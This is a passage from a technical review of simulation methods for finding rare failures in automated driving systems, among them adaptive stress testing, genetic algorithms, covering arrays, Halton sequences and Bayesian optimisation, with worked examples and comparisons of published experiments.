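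They also restarted InterFuser's drives at one-second intervals, whether or not anything risky was happening. This exhaustive search found 233 crashes in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee thus found about four times as many crashes per hour but missed about 60% of those the exhaustive search found. Some of the missed crashes may be duplicates, because the clips overlapped.

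Closeness to another road user was, by itself, a poor way to choose which moments to restart from. When Naziri and Stocco chose up to four moments per route on that basis alone, InterFuser crashed 30 times from 335 moments, compared with 93 times from 274 moments when they used the full risk ranking.

The failures rarely came from a single extreme value. For each of the five scenario types, Naziri and Stocco trained a model to predict crashes from the smallest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed in the original near miss. The models recognised 64% to 86% of the failure-prone interactions in four of the types, but only 12% to 41% of their warnings were correct across all five. This fits the idea that many failures lie in joint tails. However, the three measures describe the drive before Foresee changed it. The other car's random steering angle could take any value that CARLA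 accepts, so some crashes may have come from a single extreme swerve.

Foresee also exposed a defect in how Apollo responds when another car edges into its lane. Apollo swerved to avoid the car, then began to weave from side to side and sometimes drifted off the road. Of the 30 failures Foresee found in 144 Apollo tests, 21 were collisions with objects such as walls and poles.

### Adaptive stress testing

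None of these searches accounts for how probable a crash is. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to road vehicles.

Adaptive stress testing treats a simulation run as a sequence of disturbances, such as another driver braking suddenly, each with a known probability. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as finding the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

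Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s and then has two chances to slow down before the automated vehicle responds. Each time, it keeps its speed with probability 0.976, loses 1.5 m/s with probability 0.01 or loses 3 m/s with probability 0.001. These are the probabilities that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, assigned to no disturbance, a medium slowdown and a major one. If the two chances follow each other so quickly that the gap hardly changes, the main possibilities are:

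| First chance | Second chance | Gap needed | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | Keeps speed | 9.3 m | Safe | 95% |
| Loses 1.5 m/s | Keeps speed | 12.3 m | Safe | 1 in 100 |
| Loses 3 m/s | Keeps speed | 15.6 m | Crash | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loses 1.5 m/s | Loses 1.5 m/s | 15.6 m | Crash | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loses 3 m/s | Loses 3 m/s | 23.3 m | Crash | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A search for the most severe crash would return the last row. Adaptive stress testing would return a single major slowdown, which is about a thousand times as probable.

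Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a crash. At each step, a program picks a disturbance, and the simulator returns the disturbance's probability and whether a crash has happened. The program's reward is the logarithm of that probability, with a large penalty if the run ends safely. If a major slowdown has a probability of 0.001 and a medium one 0.01, the logarithms add up to −6.9 for one major slowdown, −9.2 for two medium ones and −13.8 for two major ones. Over many runs, the program learns to choose the path with the highest total reward.

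The most probable path to a crash depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If a major slowdown had a probability of 1 in 100,000, that path would be two medium slowdowns. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no driving data for their probabilities and assumed only that larger disturbances are rarer. With such inputs, the method cannot show whether real failures come from one extreme event or several moderate ones.

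A single most probable path also leaves out the other ways to crash. To find these, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer estimated the probability of a crash from every state of the simulation. They then drew each disturbance in proportion to its probability multiplied by the crash probability of the state it leads to. In the example, the car would lose 3 m/s at the first chance in about 48% of runs, keep its speed in 47% and lose 1.5 m/s in 5%. Every run would end in a crash, and each kind of crash would appear as often as it does among all crashes in the model. This is the ideal importance sampling distribution described earlier.

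In the test, a simple rule-based vehicle turned left across a road with four other cars. Crashes occurred in 0.11% of ordinary random runs and 22% of runs that used an approximation of the ideal distribution. To make the calculation manageable, only one of the other cars could deviate at each time step, which reduced the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28. This excludes crashes in which two drivers make a mistake at the same moment.

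### Many crashes, few defects

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly. They found a wider range by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

Genetic algorithms also tend to find the same type of crash repeatedly. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the crashes that the genetic algorithm AV-Fuzzer found in the Apollo driving system over 100 consecutive search steps, and most were of one type. AV-Fuzzer scores scenarios by distance, so it kept choosing the same few close encounters as parents of the next generation.

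Chen, Zhang and colleagues split the search into two stages. The first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other, whether or not they come close to crashing. The algorithm speeds up another car by 1 m/s if it would arrive too late for a conflict and slows it by 1 m/s if it would arrive too early. The search keeps the scenario with the most conflicts, and the second stage tries to turn each of those conflicts into a crash.

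On a straight road, this method found up to 12 types of crash with Apollo in a single run, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for another genetic algorithm, MOSAT. However, a scenario with many conflicts may still contain little variety, because one car can be involved in several of them. Other methods reward diversity directly or use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate model to the results so far.

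### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Many crashes found by search are not the tested vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues collected several examples besides the AV-Fuzzer accidents mentioned earlier. In one study, the other vehicles started at random positions and kept a constant speed, and they were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. Other vehicles were also at fault in 10 of the 31 accidents found by DriveFuzz, another search tool. This usually happens because the search objective rewards a crash whether or not the tested vehicle could have prevented it.

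Researchers have proposed two checks. A feasibility check asks whether perfect driving could have avoided the crash, and a responsibility check asks whether a careful human driver would have. In the cut-in example, suppose a perfect driver brakes at 9 m/s² with no delay, and a careful driver brakes at 6 m/s² after 1 s. The tested vehicle is the one with late sensors, and it crashes in all three of these cut-ins:

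| Cut-in | Gap a perfect driver needs | Gap a careful driver needs | Avoidable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m at 20 m/s | 22.2 m | 53.3 m | Neither |
| 11 m at 9 m/s | 4.5 m | 15.8 m | Perfect driver only |
| 4 m at 2 m/s | 0.2 m | 2.3 m | Both |

Only the last crash clearly points to a defect. A tester estimating the crash rate still has to count all three, because a crash can injure people no matter who is to blame.

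Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, built a feasibility check into the search itself. Their method controls one other car and chooses its next move twice a second:

1. A neural network trained on recorded traffic estimates the probability of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The method keeps the 20 most probable.
2. Another network estimates, for each of the 20, whether the tested vehicle could still avoid a crash by driving as well as possible.
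3. Among the moves that leave a way out, the method picks the one that brings the cars closest together. If no move leaves a way out, it picks the one that comes nearest to doing so.

Cui and colleagues measured two rates on 1,000 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The collision rate is the share of scenarios that end in a crash if the tested vehicle repeats its recorded path without reacting. The solution rate is how often a planner that can react gets through safely.

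| Version | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| Without the feasibility check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| Full method with the 10 most probable moves | 20.3% | 90.1% |
| Full method with the 100 most probable moves | 80.5% | 80.1% |

The feasibility check lowered the collision rate by about 7 percentage points and raised the solution rate by 34. However, a high solution rate means the planner passed most of the tests, so few exposed a failure. The check is a learned estimate, and part of the data used to train it came from scenarios in which the same planner was driving.

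Keeping only the 20 most probable moves makes the method less useful for studying tails, because it rules out a sudden, very unusual manoeuvre. The method can still produce a rare sequence of fairly ordinary moves. Allowing 100 moves raised the collision rate only slightly but made the other car's speeds much less like those in recorded traffic.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check whether the tested vehicle is responsible for a crash. Their method, CARS, selects the nearby car that poses the greatest threat and trains it by reinforcement learning to approach and hit the tested vehicle. After a crash, they replay the encounter with the other car's path unchanged and a model of a careful driver controlling the tested vehicle's speed. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash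 to the tested vehicle. Their main driver model follows UNECE's lane-keeping rule.

In city traffic from the nuScenes dataset, 88.7% of CARS's crashes were attributed to the tested vehicle, compared with 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% for three other crash generators. The result depends on the driver model. Two alternatives gave 79.7% and 97.1% for CARS, and all three driver models avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases. The result also depends on the tested vehicle, because a better one would avoid many of the crashes that a careful driver could avoid.

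The driver models can only brake, so the check may fail to attribute a crash to a vehicle that could have avoided it by steering. This matters most where cars approach from the side. When Xiao and colleagues applied CARS without retraining to German roundabouts, the share of attributable crashes fell to 57.5%. CARS also controls only one car at a time and does not cover pedestrians or cyclists, so it cannot produce failures that require several road users to act unusually at once.

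## Simulation experiments that spread tests or combine spreading with search

A search can keep finding the same crash and miss the rest of the parameter space. The simplest remedy is to plan all the tests in advance and spread them out, which gives exact guarantees about the values or combinations they will include. Because such a plan doesn't adapt to results, many newer methods also fit a surrogate model to the tests already run and use it to choose between exploration and exploitation.

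### Latin hypercubes and Halton sequences

In Latin hypercube sampling, a tester with time for *n* tests divides each parameter's range into *n* equal intervals, then places the tests so that every interval of every parameter contains exactly one. This guarantees even coverage of each parameter separately, however many there are, but it guarantees nothing about combinations. Suppose a tester runs five cut-ins, with gaps up to 50 m and closing speeds up to 20 m/s. Both of these plans are Latin hypercubes:

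| Closing speed | Gap needed | Gap in plan A | Result | Gap in plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.3 m | 5 m | Safe | 45 m | Safe |
| 6 m/s | 6.0 m | 15 m | Safe | 35 m | Safe |
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 25 m | Safe | 25 m | Safe |
| 14 m/s | 23.3 m | 35 m | Safe | 15 m | Crash |
| 18 m/s | 36.0 m | 45 m | Safe | 5 m | Crash |

Plan A finds nothing because it pairs high speeds with long gaps. Testers usually pair the intervals at random, so plan A is unlikely but possible.

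A Halton sequence has no fixed length, so the tester can stop at any point. To place test number *i* within the first parameter's range, the tester writes *i* in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after "0.", which gives a fraction of the range. The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the prime numbers. The first four tests lie at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 of the first range and at 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9 of the second.

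Halton sequences guarantee some coverage of parameter combinations. If the tester splits the first parameter's range into halves and the second's into thirds, any six consecutive tests include exactly one in each of the six cells. With seven parameters, the corresponding guarantee requires 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510 consecutive tests.

Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, tested a simple emergency brake in the CARLA simulator, varying the vehicle's speed and the distance at which the brake engaged. Of 70 tests chosen with a Halton sequence, two violated a rule on safe following distance. With the same number of tests, a search that combined a surrogate model with a bonus for distance from earlier tests found 11 violations. However, each method was run only once, and the search mostly tried high speeds with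 late braking, an obvious place to look for failures.

### Covering every combination of a few values

Combinatorial testing gives a stronger guarantee about combinations, but only for parameters with a limited number of values. The tester builds a covering array of strength *t*, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* parameters. For example, these four tests form an array of strength two for cut-ins at a closing speed of 10 m/s:

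| Road | Light | Gap | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Good | 30 m | 13.3 m | Safe |
| Dry | Low sun | 22 m | 18.3 m | Safe |
| Wet | Good | 22 m | 21.7 m | Safe |
| Wet | Low sun | 30 m | 26.7 m | Safe |

Every pair of values occurs in some test, including a wet road with low sun. The vehicle still passes all four tests, because it crashes only when a wet road, low sun and a 22 m gap occur together. An array of strength three would include that case, but here it would require all eight combinations. As *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) points out, an array always becomes exhaustive when its strength *t* equals the number of parameters.

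The savings are large when *t* is small. Seven parameters with ten values each have 10 million combinations, while an array of strength two needs at least 100 tests and an array of strength three at least 1,000. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the smallest array is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in general, so testers often settle for a small array that may not be the smallest.

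The evidence for using low strengths comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. That figure may not carry over to driving, where several moderate deviations can add up. In the earlier nine-parameter example, a failure required a sum of 12.7. If the highest value in the array is 2 standard deviations, strength four guarantees that any four parameters will all be at 2 in some test, but those four add up to only 8. Whether that test fails depends on the other five parameters, whose values the guarantee doesn't cover.

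For this reason, testers typically combine covering arrays with other methods. The 2019 paper describes Sim-ATAV, a tool that uses a covering array for discrete parameters, such as a car's colour, and a search for continuous ones. *ComOpT* (2021) applies combinatorial testing to categories such as weather, manoeuvre and junction type. At each step, an optimiser picks the combination that adds the most coverage, excluding impossible ones such as a left turn on a straight road. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), ComOpT found many failures in Apollo.

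### Predicting tests that nobody has run

A Gaussian process is a surrogate model that predicts a result for every untested scenario and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. It rests on a kernel *k*(*x*, *x′*), which states how strongly the results of two scenarios should correlate. A common kernel is

*k*(*x*, *x′*) = *e*^(−*d*²/(2*ℓ*²)),

where *d* is the distance between the scenarios in parameter space and *ℓ* is a length scale. Let **y** be the results so far, *K* the matrix of kernel values between the tests already run, and **k** the vector of kernel values between those tests and a new scenario *x*. The predicted mean and variance are then

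*μ(x)* = **k**ᵀ *K*⁻¹ **y** and *σ²(x)* = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ *K*⁻¹ **k**.

With only one earlier test, with result *y* and correlation *r*, these reduce to *μ* = *r·y* and *σ²* = 1 − *r*². At a correlation of 0.9, the prediction is 90% of the earlier result, with a standard deviation of 0.44. At 0.1, the prediction is 10% of that result, and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost as high as with no tests.

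In Bayesian optimisation, the tester fits such a model, uses it to choose the next test, adds the result and fits the model again. One way to choose is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which picks the scenario with the highest value of

*μ(x)* + *λσ(x)*,

where *μ* is the predicted danger and *λ* sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose a tester is choosing between two cut-ins. The fast one, at 11 m and 9 m/s, is close to earlier near misses and has a predicted danger of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The slow one, at 4 m and 2 m/s, is far from all earlier tests and has a predicted danger of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.4.

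| *λ* | Score of the fast cut-in | Score of the slow cut-in | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Fast |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Fast |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Slow |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Slow |

The choice changes at *λ* = 1.67. Above that value, the tester runs the slow cut-in and discovers the late sensors.

In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used this rule with *λ* at about 5.5 to generate 250 scenes in CARLA, varying seven parameters, including rain, traffic density and camera faults. The rule produced 92% high-risk scenes, compared with 71% for a Halton sequence, 66% for random sampling and 56% for a grid. A simpler method reached 83%. It samples at random until it finds a risky scene, then tries similar scenes until it has enough neighbours.

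The Bayesian method loses its advantage when computing time is counted. It took 897 minutes and found about 15 high-risk scenes per hour. The simpler method took 332 minutes and found about 38 per hour, and the Halton sequence took 315 minutes and found about 34. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, so a fit to 1,000 tests takes 64 times as long as a fit to 250. The fitting time matters less if each simulation is slow.

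The score combined an estimated collision hazard with actual infractions, such as running a red light, so a scene could be "high-risk" without the vehicle failing. Infractions were much less common than high scores, and the simpler method produced the most scenes with infractions.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

Most of the searches described so far need a measure of how close a test came to failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* presents a method that can work with pass or fail alone. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the probability *μ(x)* that scenario *x* fails, with uncertainty *σ(x)*. In round *t*, the tester runs three tests, one by each of these rules:

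1. Explore uncertainty: run the scenario with the highest *σ(x)·p(x)*^(1/(*αt*)).
2. Refine the failure boundary: run the scenario with the highest [*μ(x)*(1 − *μ(x)*) + *λσ(x)*]*·p(x)*^(1/(*αt*)).
3. Sample the predicted failure region: let *h(x)* = *μ(x)* + *λσ(x)*, and draw a scenario at random from the region where *h(x)* is at least 0.5, with a density proportional to *h(x)·p(x)*.

Here *p(x)* is the operational distribution and *α* is a constant. The exponent 1/(*αt*) makes the first two rules start with common scenarios and move on to rare ones. If one scenario is 100 times less probable than another, its weight is 100 times lower when *αt* is 1 but only 1.6 times lower when *αt* is 10.

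In the second rule, *μ*(1 − *μ*) is highest where the predicted failure probability is 0.5, which is the model's predicted boundary. The third rule approximates the ideal importance-sampling distribution by using the surrogate's prediction in place of the unknown failure region.

For a deterministic system, the method estimates the failure probability using a fine grid over the parameter space. It adds up *p(x)* at the grid points where the surrogate predicts failure and divides by the sum of *p(x)* over the whole grid. This requires no further tests of the real system, but the estimate omits any failure region that the surrogate misses. Ordinary importance sampling instead weights the results of real runs.

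The developers tested the rules separately and together on an artificial problem with two parameters and two square failure regions, one less probable than the other. Each version had 90 tests and five repetitions:

| Rules in use | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 93.7% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 21.7% |
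| Boundary and failure region | 44% | 24.8% |
| Exploration and failure region | 32% | 10.1% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The version that found the most failures had six times the error of the full method, which combines all three rules. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as the full method (4.4% error versus 3.6%), but it found far fewer failures. With only five repetitions, the difference in error may be due to chance.

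The full method had a clearer advantage when failures were very rare. In another artificial problem, plain sampling found no failures in about 250,000 tests. After 999 tests, the full method had an error of 0.7%, while the same surrogate had errors of 26% to 58% when fitted to Latin hypercube, grid, uniform random or Sobol tests (Sobol sequences are similar to Halton's). Those methods spread tests over the whole range, so few fell near the small part of the boundary that accounts for most of the failure probability. In a third problem, where failures were more common, a plain grid had an error of 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for the full method.

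The main practical case is a neural network that has to find the runway in camera images during an aircraft's final approach, and fails when it misses the runway. The developers generated images in a flight simulator, varying the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. Of 999 images, 571 caused a failure, and these failures fell in several separate regions of the parameter space. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of images.

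Nobody knows the network's true failure probability, so the estimate's accuracy cannot be checked in this case. The developers also assumed the distributions of angle and distance, and acknowledge that the result depends largely on those assumptions.

### Exploring less with each batch

Bayesian Safety Validation reserves a third of its tests for exploring uncertainty from beginning to end. In *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the share falls as results accumulate. The tester draws the first batch at random. In each later batch *i*, a share

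*ε* = *ε*₀·*α*^(*i* − 1)

of the tests goes to scenarios that the surrogate is unsure about, and the rest to scenarios where it predicts poor performance. The factor *α* lies between 0.9 and 1. With batches of 20, *ε*₀ = 0.8 and *α* = 0.95, exploration would receive about 15 tests in the second batch, 10 in the tenth and 6 in the twentieth.

Wang and colleagues simulated an automated vehicle merging onto a motorway while another car approaches in the main lane. The other car was one of three types. A level 0 car keeps its speed whatever the merging vehicle does. A level 1 car responds as well as it can to a vehicle that ignores it, and a level 2 car responds as well as it can to a vehicle that behaves like level 1. The level 2 car can also be made more or less selfish. In one crash with a level 2 car, both vehicles tried to give way, and the automated vehicle accelerated, coasted and then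 braked hard before they collided. A test in which the other car follows a fixed path could not have produced this interaction.

To measure coverage, Wang and colleagues drew a small ball around each failing test in parameter space and calculated the total volume of the balls, counting overlaps once. The table gives each method's result after 400 tests as a share of the volume found by 10,000 uniform random tests, or 20,000 for level 2:

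| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Simulated annealing | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Subset simulation | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Surrogate with falling exploration | 78% | 69% | 44% |

With level 1, the vehicle had three separate failure regions. Annealing found one and put many tests around a single point, while the surrogate method and subset simulation found all three. With level 2, there were two regions far apart, and subset simulation missed one. These results support mixing exploration with exploitation. They do not show that reducing the share of exploration over time helped, because Wang and colleagues did not test a constant share.

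A second rule divides each batch among the three types of car. Each type receives tests in proportion to *e*^(*ξU*), where *U* is the share of failures with that type in the previous batch. With *ξ* = 5 and failure shares of 0%, 40% and 10%, the types would receive 10%, 74% and 16% of the next batch. A type without failures still gets some tests, in case its failures are hard to find.

### Separate failure regions in a motion planner

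Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, examined how the choice rule affects the search for separate failure regions. They tested a motion planner, which computes the vehicle's path, on a straight two-lane road with a slower car ahead. The planner could fail by steering the vehicle off the road while overtaking or by finding no valid path.

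The first experiment varied the speeds of two cars and the distance between them across a full grid of 1,331 scenarios. The grid contained 108 failures, and each type of failure occurred in a single region. The most extreme swerves occurred when the speed difference was high and the distance was short.

They then compared two rules for choosing the next test, both based on a Gaussian process:

- Probability of improvement picks the test most likely to give a worse outcome than any so far. This rule tends to exploit.
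- Thompson sampling draws one random function that fits the results so far and runs the test where that function is highest. Where the model is uncertain, the random functions differ widely, so the rule also explores.

They also fitted the model to two measures. One was how far the vehicle moved sideways, which changes gradually, and the other was only whether the planner had found a path. Each combination of search method and measure had ten runs of up to 150 tests, including 15 initial tests from a Latin hypercube. Thompson sampling found both failure regions in every run with either measure. Probability of improvement missed a region in five of the ten runs with the sideways measure and two with the other.

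The next experiment added three parameters: the vehicle's starting position in its lane, the strength of side wind and road friction. The grid had 19,800 scenarios, of which 6,894 ended in failure. In 6,174 of those failures, the vehicle left the road. Thompson sampling with the sideways measure found an off-road failure quickly, but in one run it took 472 tests to find a case where the planner had no path. Alternating between the two measures made the search for that smaller region faster and more consistent.

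Awasthi and colleagues report that their method needed up to a hundred times fewer tests than the grid. But a grid is a weak baseline for finding a first failure, because it is designed to map the whole space. Based on the grid's counts, picking its scenarios at random would hit both failure regions after about 37 tests on average with three parameters and about 28 with six. With six parameters, the optimiser used 30 tests before it selected its first scenario. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exploration helps find a second failure region, but weak evidence that Bayesian optimisation beats random testing when failures are this common.

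### Keeping different kinds of crash apart

Tests spread across parameter values may still produce similar crashes. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) instead compare scenarios by the geometry of the encounter at its most dangerous moment, using two angles: the difference between the two cars' headings, and the direction of the other car as seen from the automated vehicle. These angles distinguish, for example, a side impact from a rear-end collision.

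Their method is a genetic algorithm that divides each generation into "species":

1. It ranks the scenarios from most to least dangerous.
2. The most dangerous scenario founds the first species. Each later scenario founds a new one only if its angles differ enough from those of every existing founder.
3. Crossover and mutation take place within species.
4. The founders, or more dangerous scenarios of the same kind, survive into the next generation.

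The last step protects a less dangerous kind of encounter that an ordinary genetic algorithm would soon discard.

Javanmardi and colleagues compared this angle-based version with one that forms species by parameter values. In each test, two cars entered an intersection or a roundabout, and the parameters were their entry times and the other car's speed. Each run lasted 60 generations of 500 scenarios. In the intersection run they show in detail, the parameter-based version returned six scenarios but only two kinds of encounter. The angle-based version returned four scenarios, all of different kinds, including rear-end collisions that the other version missed. At the roundabout, the parameter-based version returned nine scenarios of two kinds, while the angle-based version returned three scenarios of three kinds.

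Part of the duplication probably comes from the choice of parameters. Both cars keep a constant speed on a fixed path, so entering at 1 s and 2 s produces the same encounter as entering at 6 s and 7 s, only later. The parameter version can treat these as different scenarios. A tester could avoid this by replacing the two entry times with the difference between them.

The automated vehicle in these tests drove at a fixed 5 m/s and never reacted, so the results show which collisions are geometrically possible on these roads, not which ones a driving system would fail to avoid. This measure would also put two rear-end crashes with the same angles in the same species even if they had different causes, such as late detection and weak braking.

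### Many parameters and sudden changes

A surrogate model helps only if earlier results help predict the results of new scenarios, and they become less informative as the number of parameters grows. If the kernel's length scale is half of each parameter's range, the correlation at the typical distance between two random scenarios is 0.51 with two parameters, 0.10 with seven and 0.007 with fifteen. With fifteen parameters, most untested scenarios have nearly the same prediction and uncertainty, so the upper-confidence-bound rule provides little basis for choosing among them.

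Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, approach the same problem by trying to cover the scenario space. They treat each test as a sphere that represents all the scenarios near it. In each round, new spheres repel one another and the old ones until they overlap as little as possible, and testing continues until the spheres fill enough of the space. If a sphere's radius is a tenth of each parameter's range, filling the space takes at least 32 tests with two parameters and at least 2.1 million with seven. Ge and colleagues consider it difficult to both find critical scenarios quickly and cover the whole space.

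The difficulty of a search depends more on how many parameters affect the outcome than on how many are varied. *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios* (Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) used Bayesian optimisation on an intersection where a vehicle turns across a pedestrian's path. A full grid over the three parameters would have had 625,000 scenarios and taken 217 days. One parameter, the speed of another car, had almost no visible effect on the danger to the pedestrian. A Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each parameter can learn to ignore such a parameter, although it needs some tests to do so.

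Schütt and colleagues also found flat regions. In one version of the right turn, most of their criticality measures stopped changing once the pedestrian waited longer than about 1.5 s. A flat region gives a search no direction, and a measure that records only pass or fail is flat everywhere except at the boundary. The planner's second measure therefore gave the surrogate no information until a test happened to land in the failure region.

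Sudden jumps are more dangerous because the surrogate can make a wrong prediction with low estimated uncertainty. Suppose a tester has run slow cut-ins at 2 m/s with gaps of 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 m, which left 4.2, 5.2 and 6.2 m between the cars. A smooth surrogate would predict that a 4 m gap leaves about 2.7 m, but the late sensors cause a crash there. A kernel that allows rougher changes, such as the one in Bayesian Safety Validation, would give that prediction a higher uncertainty. However, each test then provides less information, so the tester has to run more of them.

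*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) proposes checking the surrogate's error by comparing its predictions with simulation results and calculating a limit on the difference. If the limit is too large, the tester adds random scenarios and others where the surrogate's output is especially high or low, then fits the model again. The limit is statistical, so a chosen share of scenarios may exceed it. If that share is one in 1,000, a failure region that occupies one in 10,000 of the sampled scenarios could lie entirely among these exceptions.

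## Experiments that compare sampling methods on the same task

Developers of a new sampling method usually choose both the test task and the methods they compare it with. A few experiments are fairer because they tested several methods on the same system with similar budgets. In these, search produced the most crashes, while combinatorial testing tended to find more kinds of crash. Where testers knew in advance which direction of change in the parameters was more dangerous, a simple sampler was as accurate as one that learned from its own results.

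### Measures of efficiency

Researchers score sampling methods in at least five ways:

- Tests to first failure suits a developer who stops to debug after each crash.
- Number of failures is the count within a fixed budget, including near-duplicates.
- Distinct failures is the count after grouping similar crashes.
- Share of the failure region requires knowledge of the whole region, for example from a full grid.
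- Error in the failure rate requires a known true rate.

These measures can rank the same methods differently. Suppose two methods each run 1,000 cut-ins on the vehicle with late sensors. In traffic, it crashes in fast cut-ins with probability 1 in 100,000 and in slow cut-ins at very short range with probability 3 in 100,000. The results below are invented:

| Measure | Search | Evenly spread tests |
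|---|---|---|
| First crash | Test 15 | Test 40 |
| Crashes | 300 | 25 |
| Kinds of crash | 1 (fast cut-ins) | 2 |
| Failure probability after repairs | 3 in 100,000 | 0 |

Search finds 12 times as many crashes as the comparison method, but three quarters of the original risk remains after developers fix the failures it found.

The method that causes a crash soonest does not always find the most types of crash. When Chen and colleagues tested Apollo, the genetic algorithm MOSAT needed 7 search steps on average to cause its first crash, compared with 12 for their own two-stage method, but the two-stage method found more types of crash. It found 310 crashes on average. AV-Fuzzer found about as many, but far fewer types.

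The number of distinct failures depends on how testers group them. *Dynasto* reports about 200 failures for each system tested after removing duplicates, and groups them into about 12 patterns. Other researchers measure variety by the average distance between failing tests. In tests of Apollo, the genetic algorithm in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) found twice as many failures as random testing, and the failures were more varied by this measure. But the average distance can be large even if all the failures belong to two kinds that lie far apart.

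### Two emergency brakes

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake, AEB1 and AEB2, in an industrial simulator. The scenarios came from the protocols of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, and had up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. A covering array of strength two required 978 tests, and one of strength three required 21,418. Klück and colleagues also ran random testing with 978 tests and a genetic algorithm with roughly as many, repeating both ten times.

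They distinguished five kinds of crash: a collision with the car ahead, and a frontal or side collision with either pedestrian. The table gives averages over the repetitions:

| Method | Tests | AEB1 crashes | AEB1 kinds | AEB2 crashes | AEB2 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 970 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Array of strength two | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
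| Array of strength three | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

Taken together, the two systems give the crash rates of 30.7% for search and 3.7% for random testing mentioned earlier.

Search found 5 times as many crashes as random testing with AEB1 and 12 times as many with AEB2, but only slightly more kinds of crash. With AEB1, it concentrated on scenarios in which a pedestrian crossed from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars. A pedestrian crossing from the left was in view for longer, so those crashes were rarer and the search seldom explored them.

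The arrays' advantage is harder to interpret. With AEB2, 1.3% of the tests in the strength-three array ended in a frontal collision with the pedestrian from the left. At that rate, the ten random runs should have produced about 130 such crashes in total, but they produced none. The array must therefore have contained a different mix of scenarios, which may explain part of its success. The strength-two array ran only once per system, and with AEB2 it found this kind of crash once. With AEB1, the ten random runs together found all five kinds of crash in 9,780 tests, fewer than half as many as the strength-three array used.

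### Repeated runs and tuning

With AEB2, search caused between 109 and 661 crashes per repetition under identical settings, even though each repetition combined six separate searches. Most of the difference came from collisions with the car ahead, which numbered fewer than 100 in the three weakest repetitions and more than 450 in the five strongest. A comparison based on one repetition could have shown search causing anywhere from 3 to 19 times as many crashes as the random average. Even the mean of all ten repetitions has a standard error of about 80 crashes.

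Search also needs tuning. Klück and colleagues chose the crossover and mutation probabilities after initial trials that are not included in the test counts. If tuning took 2,000 extra simulations for each system, the genetic algorithm's yield with AEB1 would fall from 20% to about 7%, still above the 4% for random testing. If the settings still work well for later versions of the vehicle, a tester can reuse them and spread the tuning simulations over many campaigns.

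### Drawing values within covered combinations

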